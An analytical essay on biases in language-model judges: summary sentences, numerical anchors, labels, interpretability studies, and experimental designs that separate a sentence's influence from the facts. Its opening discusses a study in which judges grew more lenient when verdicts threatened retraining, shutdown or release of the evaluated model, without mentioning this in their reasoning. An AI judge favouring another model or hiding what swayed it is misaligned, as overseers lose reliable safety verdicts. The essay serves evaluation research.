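The paper's headline figure is a 9.8-point drop for DeepSeek-R1, from 33.1% to 23.3%. The abstract attributes this drop to a warning about low scores, but it occurred with the sentence about high scores and release. The largest drop in this table after a warning about low scores was 7.1 points.

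The effect is less general than the paper suggests. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the sentence, for HarmBench and a second safety benchmark, WildGuard. But the drops in its detailed results average about 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard, where the judge became stricter in 13 of the 36 combinations of judge, sentence and response type. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions, the share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 called unsafe fell by up to 12.5 points, but the share of refusals it called unsafe rose by up to 11.3 points.

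A drop in "unsafe" verdicts is not always an error either. When no consequence was stated, Qwen called 10.0% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe, and each of the three consequence sentences lowered this to 7.3%. Like the comment "correct code", the sentences seem to have made the judges more lenient toward both good and bad material. The right verdict on the subtly harmful responses is also debatable. Gupta and colleagues describe their own example, an accurate paragraph about which household chemicals react with each other, as ambiguous. The overtly harmful responses are a clearer test. On these, the sentence about release lowered Qwen's detection rate from 96.0% to 92.0% and DeepSeek-V3's from 86.7% to 81.3%, but left DeepSeek-R1's almost unchanged.

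Gupta and colleagues expected the sentence about release to make the judges stricter, since a harmful model with millions of users can do more damage. The judges became more lenient instead, which the researchers call a paradox. They suggest that training has made the judges avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But a lenient verdict helps the model under evaluation in all three cases, by preventing retraining or shutdown or by allowing release, so a judge that simply favoured that model would behave the same way.

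The extra text might also have had the same effect whatever it said about scores. Each of the three prompts began its addition with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an official evaluation, while the baseline prompt had no added text. Gupta and colleagues did not test an official-sounding addition that left out the consequences, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

### Reasoning that never mentions the consequences

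DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for words and phrases that would suggest the model was taking the consequences into account, such as "retrain", "shut down" and "my verdict will". They report no matches in any of the 4,560 judgments made with a consequence in the prompt, and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias.

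A count of exactly zero is hard to believe, because the list also included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which are ordinary words in a discussion of dangerous chemicals or weapons. Thousands of judgments about harmful text would probably contain at least a few of them by chance. The search may have missed some or all of the reasoning, for instance if the software didn't save it. Even if the search worked, it covered only one judge and would have missed a paraphrase that used none of the listed words. If the result is correct, it would fit other evidence that judges leave out what influenced them. The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* almost never mentioned the source labels that swayed them.

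### Consequences and quality

"Overall, the supplier performed well" is testimony about the supplier. A sentence about consequences, such as "Suppliers who fail will lose their contracts", is equally true whether the supplier is good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the judge's estimate of the supplier's quality.

It can still be a reason to change the verdict when the facts leave room for doubt. Suppose a judge thinks that a response has probability p of being harmful. Let M be the cost of passing a harmful response and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging the response has the lower expected cost if

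p > F / (F + M)

If M is 3 and F is 1, the judge should flag anything with more than a 25% chance of being harmful, so it flags a response it rates 30% likely to be harmful. If a flag could now get a useful model shut down, F might rise to 2. The threshold would then be 40%, and the same response would pass even though the judge's estimate is still 30%. A trustworthy sentence saying that the response is safe would instead lower the estimate.

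This could justify some leniency after the warnings about retraining and shutdown, but not easily after the sentence about release. Releasing a harmful model to millions of users raises M, which lowers the threshold and should produce more flags.

The purchasing standard leaves the judge no such choice, because the company has already decided how strict to be by requiring six passes. A supplier with two passes fails whether or not it stands to lose a large contract. The company has to ask a question to judge a report, and it may need to summarise a long report, but it can leave out the line about contracts because the judge doesn't need it.

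## How one sentence can outweigh many facts

The supplier's audit report contains eight results and one closing sentence. If the judge treats all nine as evidence, it is puzzling that the closing sentence could outweigh the eight results. A hypothetical judge that uses simple arithmetic shows one way this could happen.

### A judge that adds up evidence

Suppose the judge keeps a running total L, the log-odds (natural logarithm of the odds) of a "pass" verdict. The probability of "pass" is then 1 / (1 + e^−L). Each passed check adds 0.5 to L and each failed check subtracts 0.5. Two passed checks and six failed ones give −2, or a 12% chance of "pass". If the sentence "Overall, the supplier performed well" adds 3, the total rises to +1 and the chance to 73%.

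The same sentence has a different effect on other suppliers:

| Checks passed | Total from the checks | Chance of "pass" without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | −4 | 2% | 27% |
| 2 of 8 | −2 | 12% | 73% |
| 4 of 8 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 6 of 8 | +2 | 88% | 99% |

The sentence always adds 3, but it changes the chance of a pass by 61 percentage points for the supplier with two passes and by 11 points for the one with six. Kim and Flanigan's models gave up less confident answers more often than confident ones. This additive model predicts much the same pattern without assuming that an unsure judge gives the sentence more weight.

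The weights are made up, but they help show where the judgment goes wrong. Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20, which is how a Bayesian would treat a reviewer who is right 95% of the time. That weight is high for the auditor but plausible. The weight on the checks is much harder to justify, because each result changes the odds by a factor of only 1.6, although the eight results together settle the question. If each check counted for 2 instead of 0.5, the total would be −8 without the sentence and −5 with it, and the supplier would have less than a 1% chance of passing in either case. A summary sentence can therefore mislead a judge that gives the sentence too much weight or the facts too little.

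A judge may give the facts too little weight because using them takes several steps. It has to find all eight results, recognise which are failures, count the passes and compare the count with six, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. The closing sentence already gives an overall assessment, so the judge only has to connect "performed well" with "pass".

The invented judge also never applies the purchasing standard. Even without the sentence, it gives a supplier with five passes a 73% chance of passing, when the right answer is "fail". A judge that counted the five passes and compared them with the required six would not need a running total, so the sentence would have no total to add to.

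### Feelings stored in a comma

Real language models add things up, in a sense. A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the logit for "pass" minus the logit for "fail" is the log-odds of "pass" over "fail". Each token in the text has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model computes its logits from the last token's list.

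The terms in this sum, though, are the outputs of the model's components, not the checks in the audit. To find out which parts of a text matter, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In activation patching, they run the model on one text and save its internal numbers. Then they run it on a slightly different text, replace the numbers in one place with the saved ones, and measure how far the answer moves toward the first text's answer.

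Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used this method on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that are very small by current standards. They found that a single direction in the residual stream, or one weighted combination of its numbers, mostly captured whether a text was positive or negative. A word's reading along this direction also depended on context. In GPT-2's first layer, "fail" in "You never fail" counted as negative, but a few layers later it counted as positive.

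The finding most relevant to summary sentences concerns punctuation. Pythia-2.8B read short stories in which, for example, John hates parties and Mark loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether John feels excited or nervous. Tigges and colleagues patched the statements about who liked parties and measured the change in the difference between the two answers' logits:

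- Patching the whole statement, including the comma at its end, reduced the difference by 75%.
- Patching the words but not the comma reduced it by 38%.
- Patching only the comma reduced it by 37%.

A comma doesn't express any feeling about parties, so the model must have stored the meaning of the preceding words at the comma and read it from there later. The researchers call this the summarization motif.

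Distance made the punctuation more important. When the researchers added irrelevant text after each statement, such as a remark about John's red hat, the effect of patching the full stops grew relative to the effect of patching the words before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after the statement | Effect of the full stops divided by effect of the words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
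| 22 | 1.15 |

They also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. The commas had a smaller share of the effect on the logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was removed from every token and by 18% when it was removed only from the commas. Removing random directions from every token changed either measure by less than 1%.

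The experiment compared punctuation with the words just before it, not one sentence with another, and its longest gap was 22 tokens, while an audit report has thousands. It therefore doesn't show whether a model judges a long report from stored summaries of its parts. If a model does this, the auditor's sentence would have an advantage, because it concerns the whole supplier and needs no further combining. But the model may also store "failed" after each row of the table, which would give it six negative summaries and one positive.

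The party stories also count against the idea that a favourable sentence makes everything near it seem favourable. Each story contained one person who loved parties and one who hated them, and Pythia correctly distinguished between the two.

### Numbers from a slot machine

More recent work on what happens inside models uses numerical anchors, which are easier to control than sentences. Huang, Bie and colleagues wrote 100 questions with two kinds of anchor for *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). Sixty questions asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for its own estimate. The other 40 began with an irrelevant number, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then asked for something like the weight of a pelican.

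They asked each question 100 times per condition. For the fjord type, they divided the difference between the median answers after a high and a low anchor by the difference between the anchors. The result is w, the strength of the pull in the simple model of anchoring, and it is typically between 0.4 and 0.6 for people. A question counted as anchored if w was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the pelican type, the answers had to differ significantly from those given without the number, by more than 20% on average. These are the shares of questions that counted as anchored for five of the eleven models:

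| Model | Higher-or-lower question | Slot-machine number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The slot machine had little effect on the stronger models' answers, but the answers still moved toward a number that sounded relevant. The two columns use different thresholds, so the gap between them is only suggestive. A sensible reader would likely show the same pattern, since they might assume that whoever asked about 2,500 fjords had some reason to choose that number. An auditor's verdict is at least as relevant as the number of fjords, so resistance to the slot machine is weak evidence of resistance to the auditor.

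Neither measure accounts for direction, so an answer that moved away from the anchor could also count as anchored. Large random variation in a model's answers also raises the slot-machine measure, which probably inflates the rates for weak models.

Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the source of the effect. They placed it mainly in the models' early layers and found that the anchor's own tokens mattered less than they had expected. They describe anchoring as shallow and recommend reasoning as a partial cure, since the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates. But those models were also among the largest tested, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, was anchored on 27.3% of all questions, compared with 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

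The difference between a relevant and an irrelevant anchor deserves a measure of its own. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) defines one, called source selectivity. For each kind of anchor, it calculates an index:

(ln estimate after high anchor − ln estimate after low anchor) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

If anchors of 10 and 1,000 lead to estimates of 50 and 200, the index is 1.39 / 4.61, or about 0.30. Source selectivity is the index for informative anchors minus the index for irrelevant ones. A model that scores 0.30 on both has a selectivity of 0, meaning that informative anchors influence it no more than irrelevant ones. If it scored only 0.05 on irrelevant anchors, its selectivity would be 0.25, showing that it gives more weight to informative ones. The same subtraction would work for evaluative sentences, with a knowledgeable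 reviewer's verdict as the informative anchor and a verdict known to be random as the irrelevant one.

### Pathways in Qwen and Llama

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman looked for the connections in a model that carry the influence of an irrelevant number, called an anchor. They used 100 estimation questions, each with nine possible answers that included the correct one, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine contained one of the anchors, and in the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in its base version and its instruction-tuned version, which has further training in following requests.

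As expected, low numbers lowered the average answer in all four models, by 3.5% to 14.1% of the range of options, and high numbers raised it by 2.3% to 20.2%. To trace the effect, the researchers subtracted the anchor's logit from the correct answer's. This difference fell in every model when the number appeared.

They ranked the connections between the model's components by an estimate of how much each contributed to that fall. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections in their state without the number and set everything else to its state with the number. For low numbers in the base Qwen model, keeping the top 5% of connections restored about 92% of the lost difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, keeping 5% restored only 41%.

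The influential connections were in the middle and late layers of Qwen but in the earlier layers of Llama. The effect is therefore not always shallow, although Huang and colleagues used a different method and other questions. Within each model, about two thirds of the top connections for low numbers were also top connections for high numbers. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. When the researchers used the instruction-tuned Qwen's ranking on the base model, the top 5% of connections restored only 29% of the difference instead of 92%. A developer who found and weakened an anchoring pathway would have to look for it again after further training.

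These pathways may partly carry a tendency to favour options that repeat something from the prompt, which is simpler than a pull toward a value. The anchor is one of the nine options, so the same number appears in the slot-machine sentence and in the list of answers. Favouring the repeated number would produce the same fall in the logit difference, and it would use the same connections for high and low numbers. This tendency would give "performed well" no advantage, because the phrase repeats neither "pass" nor "fail".

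The number of options also matters. With nine options, the low number lowered the average answer and the high number raised it on 58% to 93% of questions, depending on the model. With two options, this happened on 87% of questions for the base Llama model and 38% for the instruction-tuned one, and on 27% and 2% for the corresponding Qwen models. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers moved away from the high number by an average of 42% of the range. An audit verdict has two options, so the pathways found with nine may not affect it.

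The paper also describes earlier behavioural work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. The invented judge behaves the same way, because a total far from zero protects it even when that total is on the wrong side.

### Which part of the prompt gets the credit

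Researchers can also estimate the influence of part of a prompt without looking inside the model. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) split versions of the wheel-of-fortune question into four fields: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the number itself. For each of the 16 combinations of fields, six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, assigned a probability to every answer from 0% to 100%. The number's influence on an answer was measured by its Banzhaf value, which is the average change in the answer's log-probability when the number is added to each of the eight combinations of the other fields.

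Higher anchors mostly raised the models' expected answers. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median rise across the models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points between the medians in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But the credit an anchor received often didn't match its effect on the answer. In GPT-Neo, the smaller anchor frequently got more credit, even though the larger one raised the answer.

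This may be because Valencia-Clavijo averages the credit over all 101 answers. The average measures whether the number makes percentages in general more likely, not whether it favours high percentages. If 65 made every answer from 0% to 100% twice as likely as 10 did, its credit would rise, but the expected answer would stay the same. He also notes that the method doesn't identify the mechanism inside the model.

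For the audit, it would be useful to subtract the sentence's credit for "fail" from its credit for "pass". The difference is the amount the sentence adds to the log-odds of "pass", which was 3 for the invented judge. This would measure the sentence's influence but not explain it.

### From numbers to sentences

These experiments show that a small model can store the gist of a clause in one place and use it later, and that irrelevant content can reach the answer through a fairly small set of connections. None of them gave a model a document whose conclusion contradicted its facts, so it is a conjecture that a judge stores "performed well" in this way and that the stored verdict outweighs a count the judge never finished. Current frontier models are also far larger than any model these researchers patched, and many reason at length before answering.

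The closest work on sentences concerns those that models write themselves. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026) studied cases where four reasoning models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. They generated over 200,000 alternative continuations to identify the sentences in the reasoning that committed a model to agreeing. A simple classifier that used the model's internal numbers detected these sentences with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

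This may explain why written reasoning helps in some experiments and hurts in others. When a judge writes "two checks passed and the standard requires six", it combines eight scattered results into one sentence that is as easy to use as the auditor's. If that sentence added −4 to the invented judge's total, the total would fall from +1 to −3, and the chance of a pass from 73% to 5%. But a judge that starts by writing "the auditor was satisfied with the supplier" adds a second sentence in favor of the wrong verdict. Kim and Flanigan's models may have done something like this, as they often adopted the misleading note in their reasoning.

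### Labels on nearly equal summaries

If a judge writes down its reasons, it might seem enough to read them. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels that say nothing about the quality of a text change a judge's verdicts and explanations. They ask for cue invariance, which means that verdicts stay the same when only the cue changes. With r for the verdict, X for the texts and C for the cue, the condition is:

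Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

They require the same of the explanation's measurable properties.

In most of the tests, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. One language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was usually little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

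- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 labelled as the work of a language model, and summary 2 as the work of an older method that extracts sentences. With these paraphrases, the label on summary 2 was in fact false.
- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: labels that sound credible but carry no information.
- Reveal-After: swapped labels first, then the "true" ones after the verdict.

The researchers also compared three prompts. In the plain one, they asked the judge to choose the better summary and explain briefly. The structured one added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, supporting each note with a quotation or reference, without giving a verdict. It then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes. Finally, it adds up the scores and ranks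 the summaries.

Averaged over the five judges, the recorded verdicts were:

| Prompt | Verdict | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Summary 1 | 50.6% | 92.2% | 86.2% | 75.8% |
| | Tie | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured | Summary 1 | 14.5% | 78.6% | 78.1% | 57.7% |
| | Tie | 76.3% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Summary 1 | 5.4% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
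| | Tie | 89.3% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |

With the plain and structured prompts, the labels clearly changed the verdicts. With Proof-Before-Preference, they made almost no difference.

The effect of the labels is less clear. Swapping them should have reversed a preference for summaries labeled as a language model's, but the judges chose summary 1 almost as often as before. If "summary 1" refers to the same text throughout, as Tapwal and colleagues state, then adding labels changed the judges' choices a great deal, but it hardly mattered which text had which label. If the counts instead follow the "language model" label, the judges preferred whichever text had it. Tapwal and colleagues don't resolve this in their discussion, where they describe the plain judges as strongly anchored by swapped labels in one passage and barely anchored in another.

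The Reveal-After results fit the second interpretation better. When the judges were shown the "true" labels, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the plain and structured prompts, as they would if they followed the label. Under Proof-Before-Preference, they changed 5% to 22%. But a correction can also make a judge change its answer, whatever the label is.

In another test, the judges compared two identical texts with different labels and called them a tie about 98% of the time. A judge may need some difference between the texts, however trivial, to justify a preference that came from the label. The paper doesn't report which prompt produced this result, so the high tie rate may only reflect a prompt that made ties easy to choose.

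### What the explanations did

Tapwal and colleagues also tested whether labels change a judge's reasons when the verdict stays the same, which they call rationalization. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated two measures. Explanation drift is the distance between the explanations written with and without labels, from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite. Label alignment is the share of explanations whose embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label.

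The researchers report drift of 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. Those values are hard to accept as distances, because unrelated directions are 0.5 apart on this scale. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have to be further apart than two unrelated texts. The researchers also define the share of explanations whose drift exceeds some threshold, and 0.75 to 0.81 would be more believable as that share.

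Label alignment was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the other three. Even Mistral's explanations were closer to the wrong label's description more often than not. We can't tell whether the labels raised or lowered alignment without a baseline from explanations written without seeing the labels. The changes in verdicts are the study's stronger evidence.

Rewriting one summary in a more assertive tone gives a better view of rationalization, because the same measures can be compared across prompts:

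| Prompt | Verdicts that moved toward the assertive summary | Explanations that matched the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 to 11 points | 48% to 67% |
| Structured | 8 to 14 points | 50% to 70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0 to 2 points | 18% to 26% |

The structured prompt again did worse than the plain one, perhaps because a criterion such as fluency led the judges to reward confidence. The study reports no confidence intervals, so small differences between prompts may be due to chance.

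### Evidence first, verdict last

Proof-Before-Preference performed well partly because nearly every pair in the test was a tie. On such a test, a judge that always answers "tie" is perfectly cue-invariant and right more than 90% of the time. Tapwal and colleagues accept that cue invariance is necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. They don't show how often Proof-Before-Preference picks the better summary when one is clearly better. Whole-number scores also make ties more likely, so some of the stability might come from the scoring rather than the notes.

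For the supplier audit, the method would have the judge quote all eight rows, mark each as passed or failed, and count the passes before giving a verdict. This should help with the invented judge's main weakness, which was that it gave the facts too little weight.

Unlike the labels on the summaries, however, the auditor's sentence is part of the text being judged. A judge had no good reason to quote the labels as evidence, but one that has to support its notes with quotations can quote "Overall, the supplier performed well" and lock it in with the rest. The instructions would need to specify that only the eight results count as evidence. Brown's checklist made Sonnet cite an observation for every requirement, but this barely reduced Sonnet's harmful flips.

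The judge also sees the cue while it takes its notes. A favorable cue might lead it to describe a supplier's failed calibration check as a minor lapse, and a score based only on the notes would repeat the mistake. Finalizing the notes before the verdict stops the judge from rewriting them later, but it doesn't prevent the cue from biasing them as they are written.

### What a good explanation leaves open

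A judge that gives its verdict first writes the explanation with the verdict already on the page. It can usually find something true to say in support. Here are two invented explanations for the same supplier:

- "The supplier does not meet the standard. It failed six checks, including delivery, defects and calibration."
- "The supplier meets the standard. Its staff training and fire safety were satisfactory, and the auditor was pleased with its overall performance."

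Every statement after the verdict is arguably true in both explanations. The second is wrong because of what it leaves out, and a reader who hasn't seen the table wouldn't notice the omission.

An explanation that cites real facts is only weak evidence that those facts decided the verdict. Suppose judges cite real facts in 95% of explanations when the facts decided the verdict, and in 90% when a sentence did. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, an explanation that cites real facts raises the probability that the facts decided the verdict from 50% to about 51%.

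Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict removes the simplest form of this problem, but the judge has already read the cue before it starts reasoning. Tapwal and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models relied on hidden cues and left them out of their step-by-step reasoning. In such cases the model produces an argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

An explanation that contradicts its own verdict is more informative because it shows that there was a mistake, as when the judge counted all 200 customer records and then failed the work, or when the model rejected Option B and then chose it. A program or a second reader can look for such contradictions without knowing the right answer, but this finds only the mistakes where the explanation reported the facts correctly.

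## Testing whether the sentence or the facts decide

A judge's explanation is weak evidence of what decided its verdict, so an experimenter has to change the facts and the sentence separately and see how each change affects the verdict. Most experiments on evaluative sentences changed only one of the two, or changed both together, so their results can't show whether the sentence or the facts had more influence.

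### Eight versions of each report

The supplier audit suits such a test because a count settles the right verdict. The experimenter writes a favourable version, in which the supplier passes seven of the eight checks, and an unfavourable version, in which it passes two. Each version then gets one of four endings:

| Ending | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Overall, the supplier performed well." | Favourable verdict |
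| "Overall, the supplier performed badly." | Unfavourable verdict |
| "The audit happened on Tuesday." | Shows the effect of adding any sentence of that length |
| No sentence | Shows how well the judge reads the facts |

Combining two sets of facts with four endings gives eight versions of the report. The judge reads each one in a fresh conversation, with the same standard and the same question. The experimenter needs a few hundred reports about different suppliers, with the checks in different orders, and several wordings of each closing sentence. Otherwise the result may hold only for one report or one wording.

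The facts alone must determine the right verdict. For the audit, a short program can count the passes. Where the right verdict takes judgment, people have to confirm it, because edits often don't have the intended effect. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit scientific claims. Some edits were meant to make a claim go further than its evidence, and others to preserve its meaning. Three annotators then compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the right verdict, but only 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

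Neutral filler caused much of the trouble. The editing model had padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which sound empty but add claims of their own. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the padding had changed the strength of the claim. Three rewrites of the prompt didn't fix this. A program that rejected any sentence containing a listed phrase lowered the figure to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed too often, so the researchers dropped the padded sentences. "The audit happened on Tuesday" is probably safe as filler. "The auditor visited twice" is riskier, since a second visit could suggest either thoroughness or trouble. A real message about an unrelated bug, which Li used, is another good placebo.

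The judge must also reach the right verdict when the summary sentence is absent. If it doesn't, the problem is in how it reads the facts, and making the sentence less prominent won't help.

### Influence and domination

Suppose the judge accepts the following shares of suppliers. All the numbers are invented.

| | Favourable sentence | Unfavourable sentence | Neutral sentence | No sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
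| Favourable facts | 96% | 70% | 89% | 90% |
| Unfavourable facts | 45% | 5% | 11% | 10% |

The neutral sentence has little effect on the judge, so the judge is responding to what the other sentences claim. The first two columns are enough to compare the sentence with the facts.

The facts effect F is the average rise in acceptance when the facts change from unfavourable to favourable and the sentence stays the same. The rise is 96 − 45 = 51 points with the favourable sentence and 70 − 5 = 65 points with the unfavourable one, so F is 58 points. The sentence effect S is the average rise when the sentence changes from unfavourable to favourable and the facts stay the same. The rise is 96 − 70 = 26 points with favourable facts and 45 − 5 = 40 points with unfavourable ones, so S is 33 points.

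On a conflict item, the sentence and the facts support opposite verdicts. When the facts are favourable and the sentence is unfavourable, the judge rejects the supplier 30% of the time. When the facts are unfavourable and the sentence is favourable, it accepts the supplier 45% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds, the judge's verdict agrees with the sentence on 37.5% of conflict items.

The same figure follows from F and S. Call the four acceptance rates a (both favourable), b (only the facts favourable), c (only the sentence favourable) and d (both unfavourable), written as proportions. Then:

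F = (a − c + b − d) / 2

S = (a − b + c − d) / 2

F − S = b − c

The share of conflict items on which the verdict follows the sentence is ((1 − b) + c) / 2, or (1 − (b − c)) / 2. Replacing b − c with F − S gives

share following the sentence = (1 + S − F) / 2

With F = 0.58 and S = 0.33, this is 0.75 / 2, or 37.5%.

The sentence influences the judge if S is above zero, but it dominates only if S is larger than F, which puts the share above 50%. The sentence clearly influences the invented judge, changing a third of its verdicts on average, but the judge still follows the facts on most conflict items. Reporting only S would make this judge look worse than it is, and reporting only how often it follows the facts might miss the sentence's influence.

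The sentence accounts for a net increase of about 27.5 points in errors, not the full 37.5%. The judge already gets 10% of the reports wrong without any sentence, and those mistakes would happen to agree with a misleading one. The problem is worse for a judge that rejects every supplier. Its F and S are both zero, so the formula gives 50%, although the judge ignores both the sentence and the facts. The results need to include F, S and the rates without a sentence.

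The effect of the sentence looks much larger for bad suppliers than for good ones (40 points versus 26). In log-odds the effects are closer (2.7 and 2.3), so this judge behaves much like the earlier one that adds a fixed amount for the sentence.

The same figures show when the sentence is worth keeping. The judge is right on (1 + F + S) / 2 = 95.5% of items when the sentence agrees with the facts and on (1 + F − S) / 2 = 62.5% when it doesn't, compared with 90% when there is no sentence. If a proportion q of real sentences agree with the facts, the judge does better with them when

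0.955q + 0.625(1 − q) > 0.90

so q has to be above about 83%. Auditors may well meet that bar. A sentence that an agent writes about its own work often won't.

### A judge that never moves

A judge can have a sentence effect of zero and still be useless. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the right answer unchanged, and change it when an edit changes the right answer. These requirements are independent, so a good result on one is not evidence that the judge meets the other.

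Their seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. They would therefore have scored very well on a test made up only of harmless edits. The judges noticed 44.5% of edits that extended a claim to a new domain and 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge. These edits were often only a few words long, so a judge would surely notice more easily that a supplier had failed five more checks.

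Pass/fail verdicts are also hard to compare across judges, because some judges are more lenient than others. Chen and colleagues asked for a graded score and chose the cutoff themselves, which let them compare sensitivity at the same level of stability. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, also generates both kinds of test, checking that scores stay the same when an edit preserves the meaning and change when it doesn't.

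### Counting flips without counting chance

The acceptance rates show the net effect of a sentence. To see how many individual verdicts it reverses, the experimenter has to compare each report with itself. Let A be the judge's accuracy without the sentence, and let h and g again be the harmful flip rate (out of correct verdicts) and the helpful flip rate (out of wrong ones). The judge's accuracy with the sentence is then

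A(1 − h) + (1 − A)g

Different flip rates can produce the same net effect. The invented judge accepts 10 of 100 bad suppliers without a sentence and 45 with the favourable one. It may have reversed 35 of its 90 correct rejections and kept its 10 mistakes, which makes h 39% and g 0%. Or it may have reversed 40 correct rejections and corrected 5 of its 10 mistakes, which makes h 44% and g 50%.

Those five corrections can't be credited to the sentence, because the judge could make as many on a rerun without it. Suppose the judge always rejects 80 of the 100 bad suppliers and rejects each of the other 20 with 50% probability. In one run without a sentence, it will reject about 90. If the experimenter runs the same reports again, about 5 of those 90 correct verdicts will become wrong, and about 5 of the 10 wrong ones will become correct. The harmful flip rate is 5.6% and the helpful rate is 50%,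 although nothing has changed. The helpful rate is higher because every wrong verdict came from a report that the judge had a 50% chance of getting right on the rerun.

The test needs at least two runs without the summary sentence and one with it. The first run without it is used to sort the verdicts into correct and wrong. The second shows how often verdicts change by chance, and the run with the sentence shows how often they change when the judge sees it. Brown and colleagues left out the second run without the sentence.

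An LLM judge's verdicts can vary substantially by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare the same pairs of answers 50 times, for 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge the rate exceeded 20% on eight questions. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

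Yagubyan reports that about one in seven verdicts would change if someone ran the judge again, but that figure is too low for an unstable question. If a judge splits 86 to 14, two of its runs will disagree 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. But Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between runs, so a preference for whichever answer came first could account for some of the instability. A judge that can count two passes out of eight should be much steadier, but the experimenter has to measure how steady each judge is.

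When the probability of each possible next token is available, one call to a model can replace many repetitions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses this method with five open models, each of which judges every item under all six conditions and answers only "A" or "B". The method works poorly for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the final token then depends on the preceding reasoning.

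### A noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting the chance rate is the right correction, but it can hide a real effect in a very erratic judge, as Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) show in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions that asked for the same thing, and issued one of the instructions twice. Their measure is the share of verdicts that agree across the two wordings minus the share that agree when the wording is identical.

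These are the results for two of the judges, which rated the coherence of texts from 1 to 5:

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement with itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 100.0% | -33.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.8% | 63.0% | -0.2 points |

DeepSeek agreed with itself so rarely that new wording had little room to reduce its agreement further, so the difference alone makes it look almost immune to rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from results where the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They also found that running Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program, instead of calling it directly, shrank the measured effect by 40% to 86%, mostly because the judge became less consistent, so a company should test its judge in the setup it will use.

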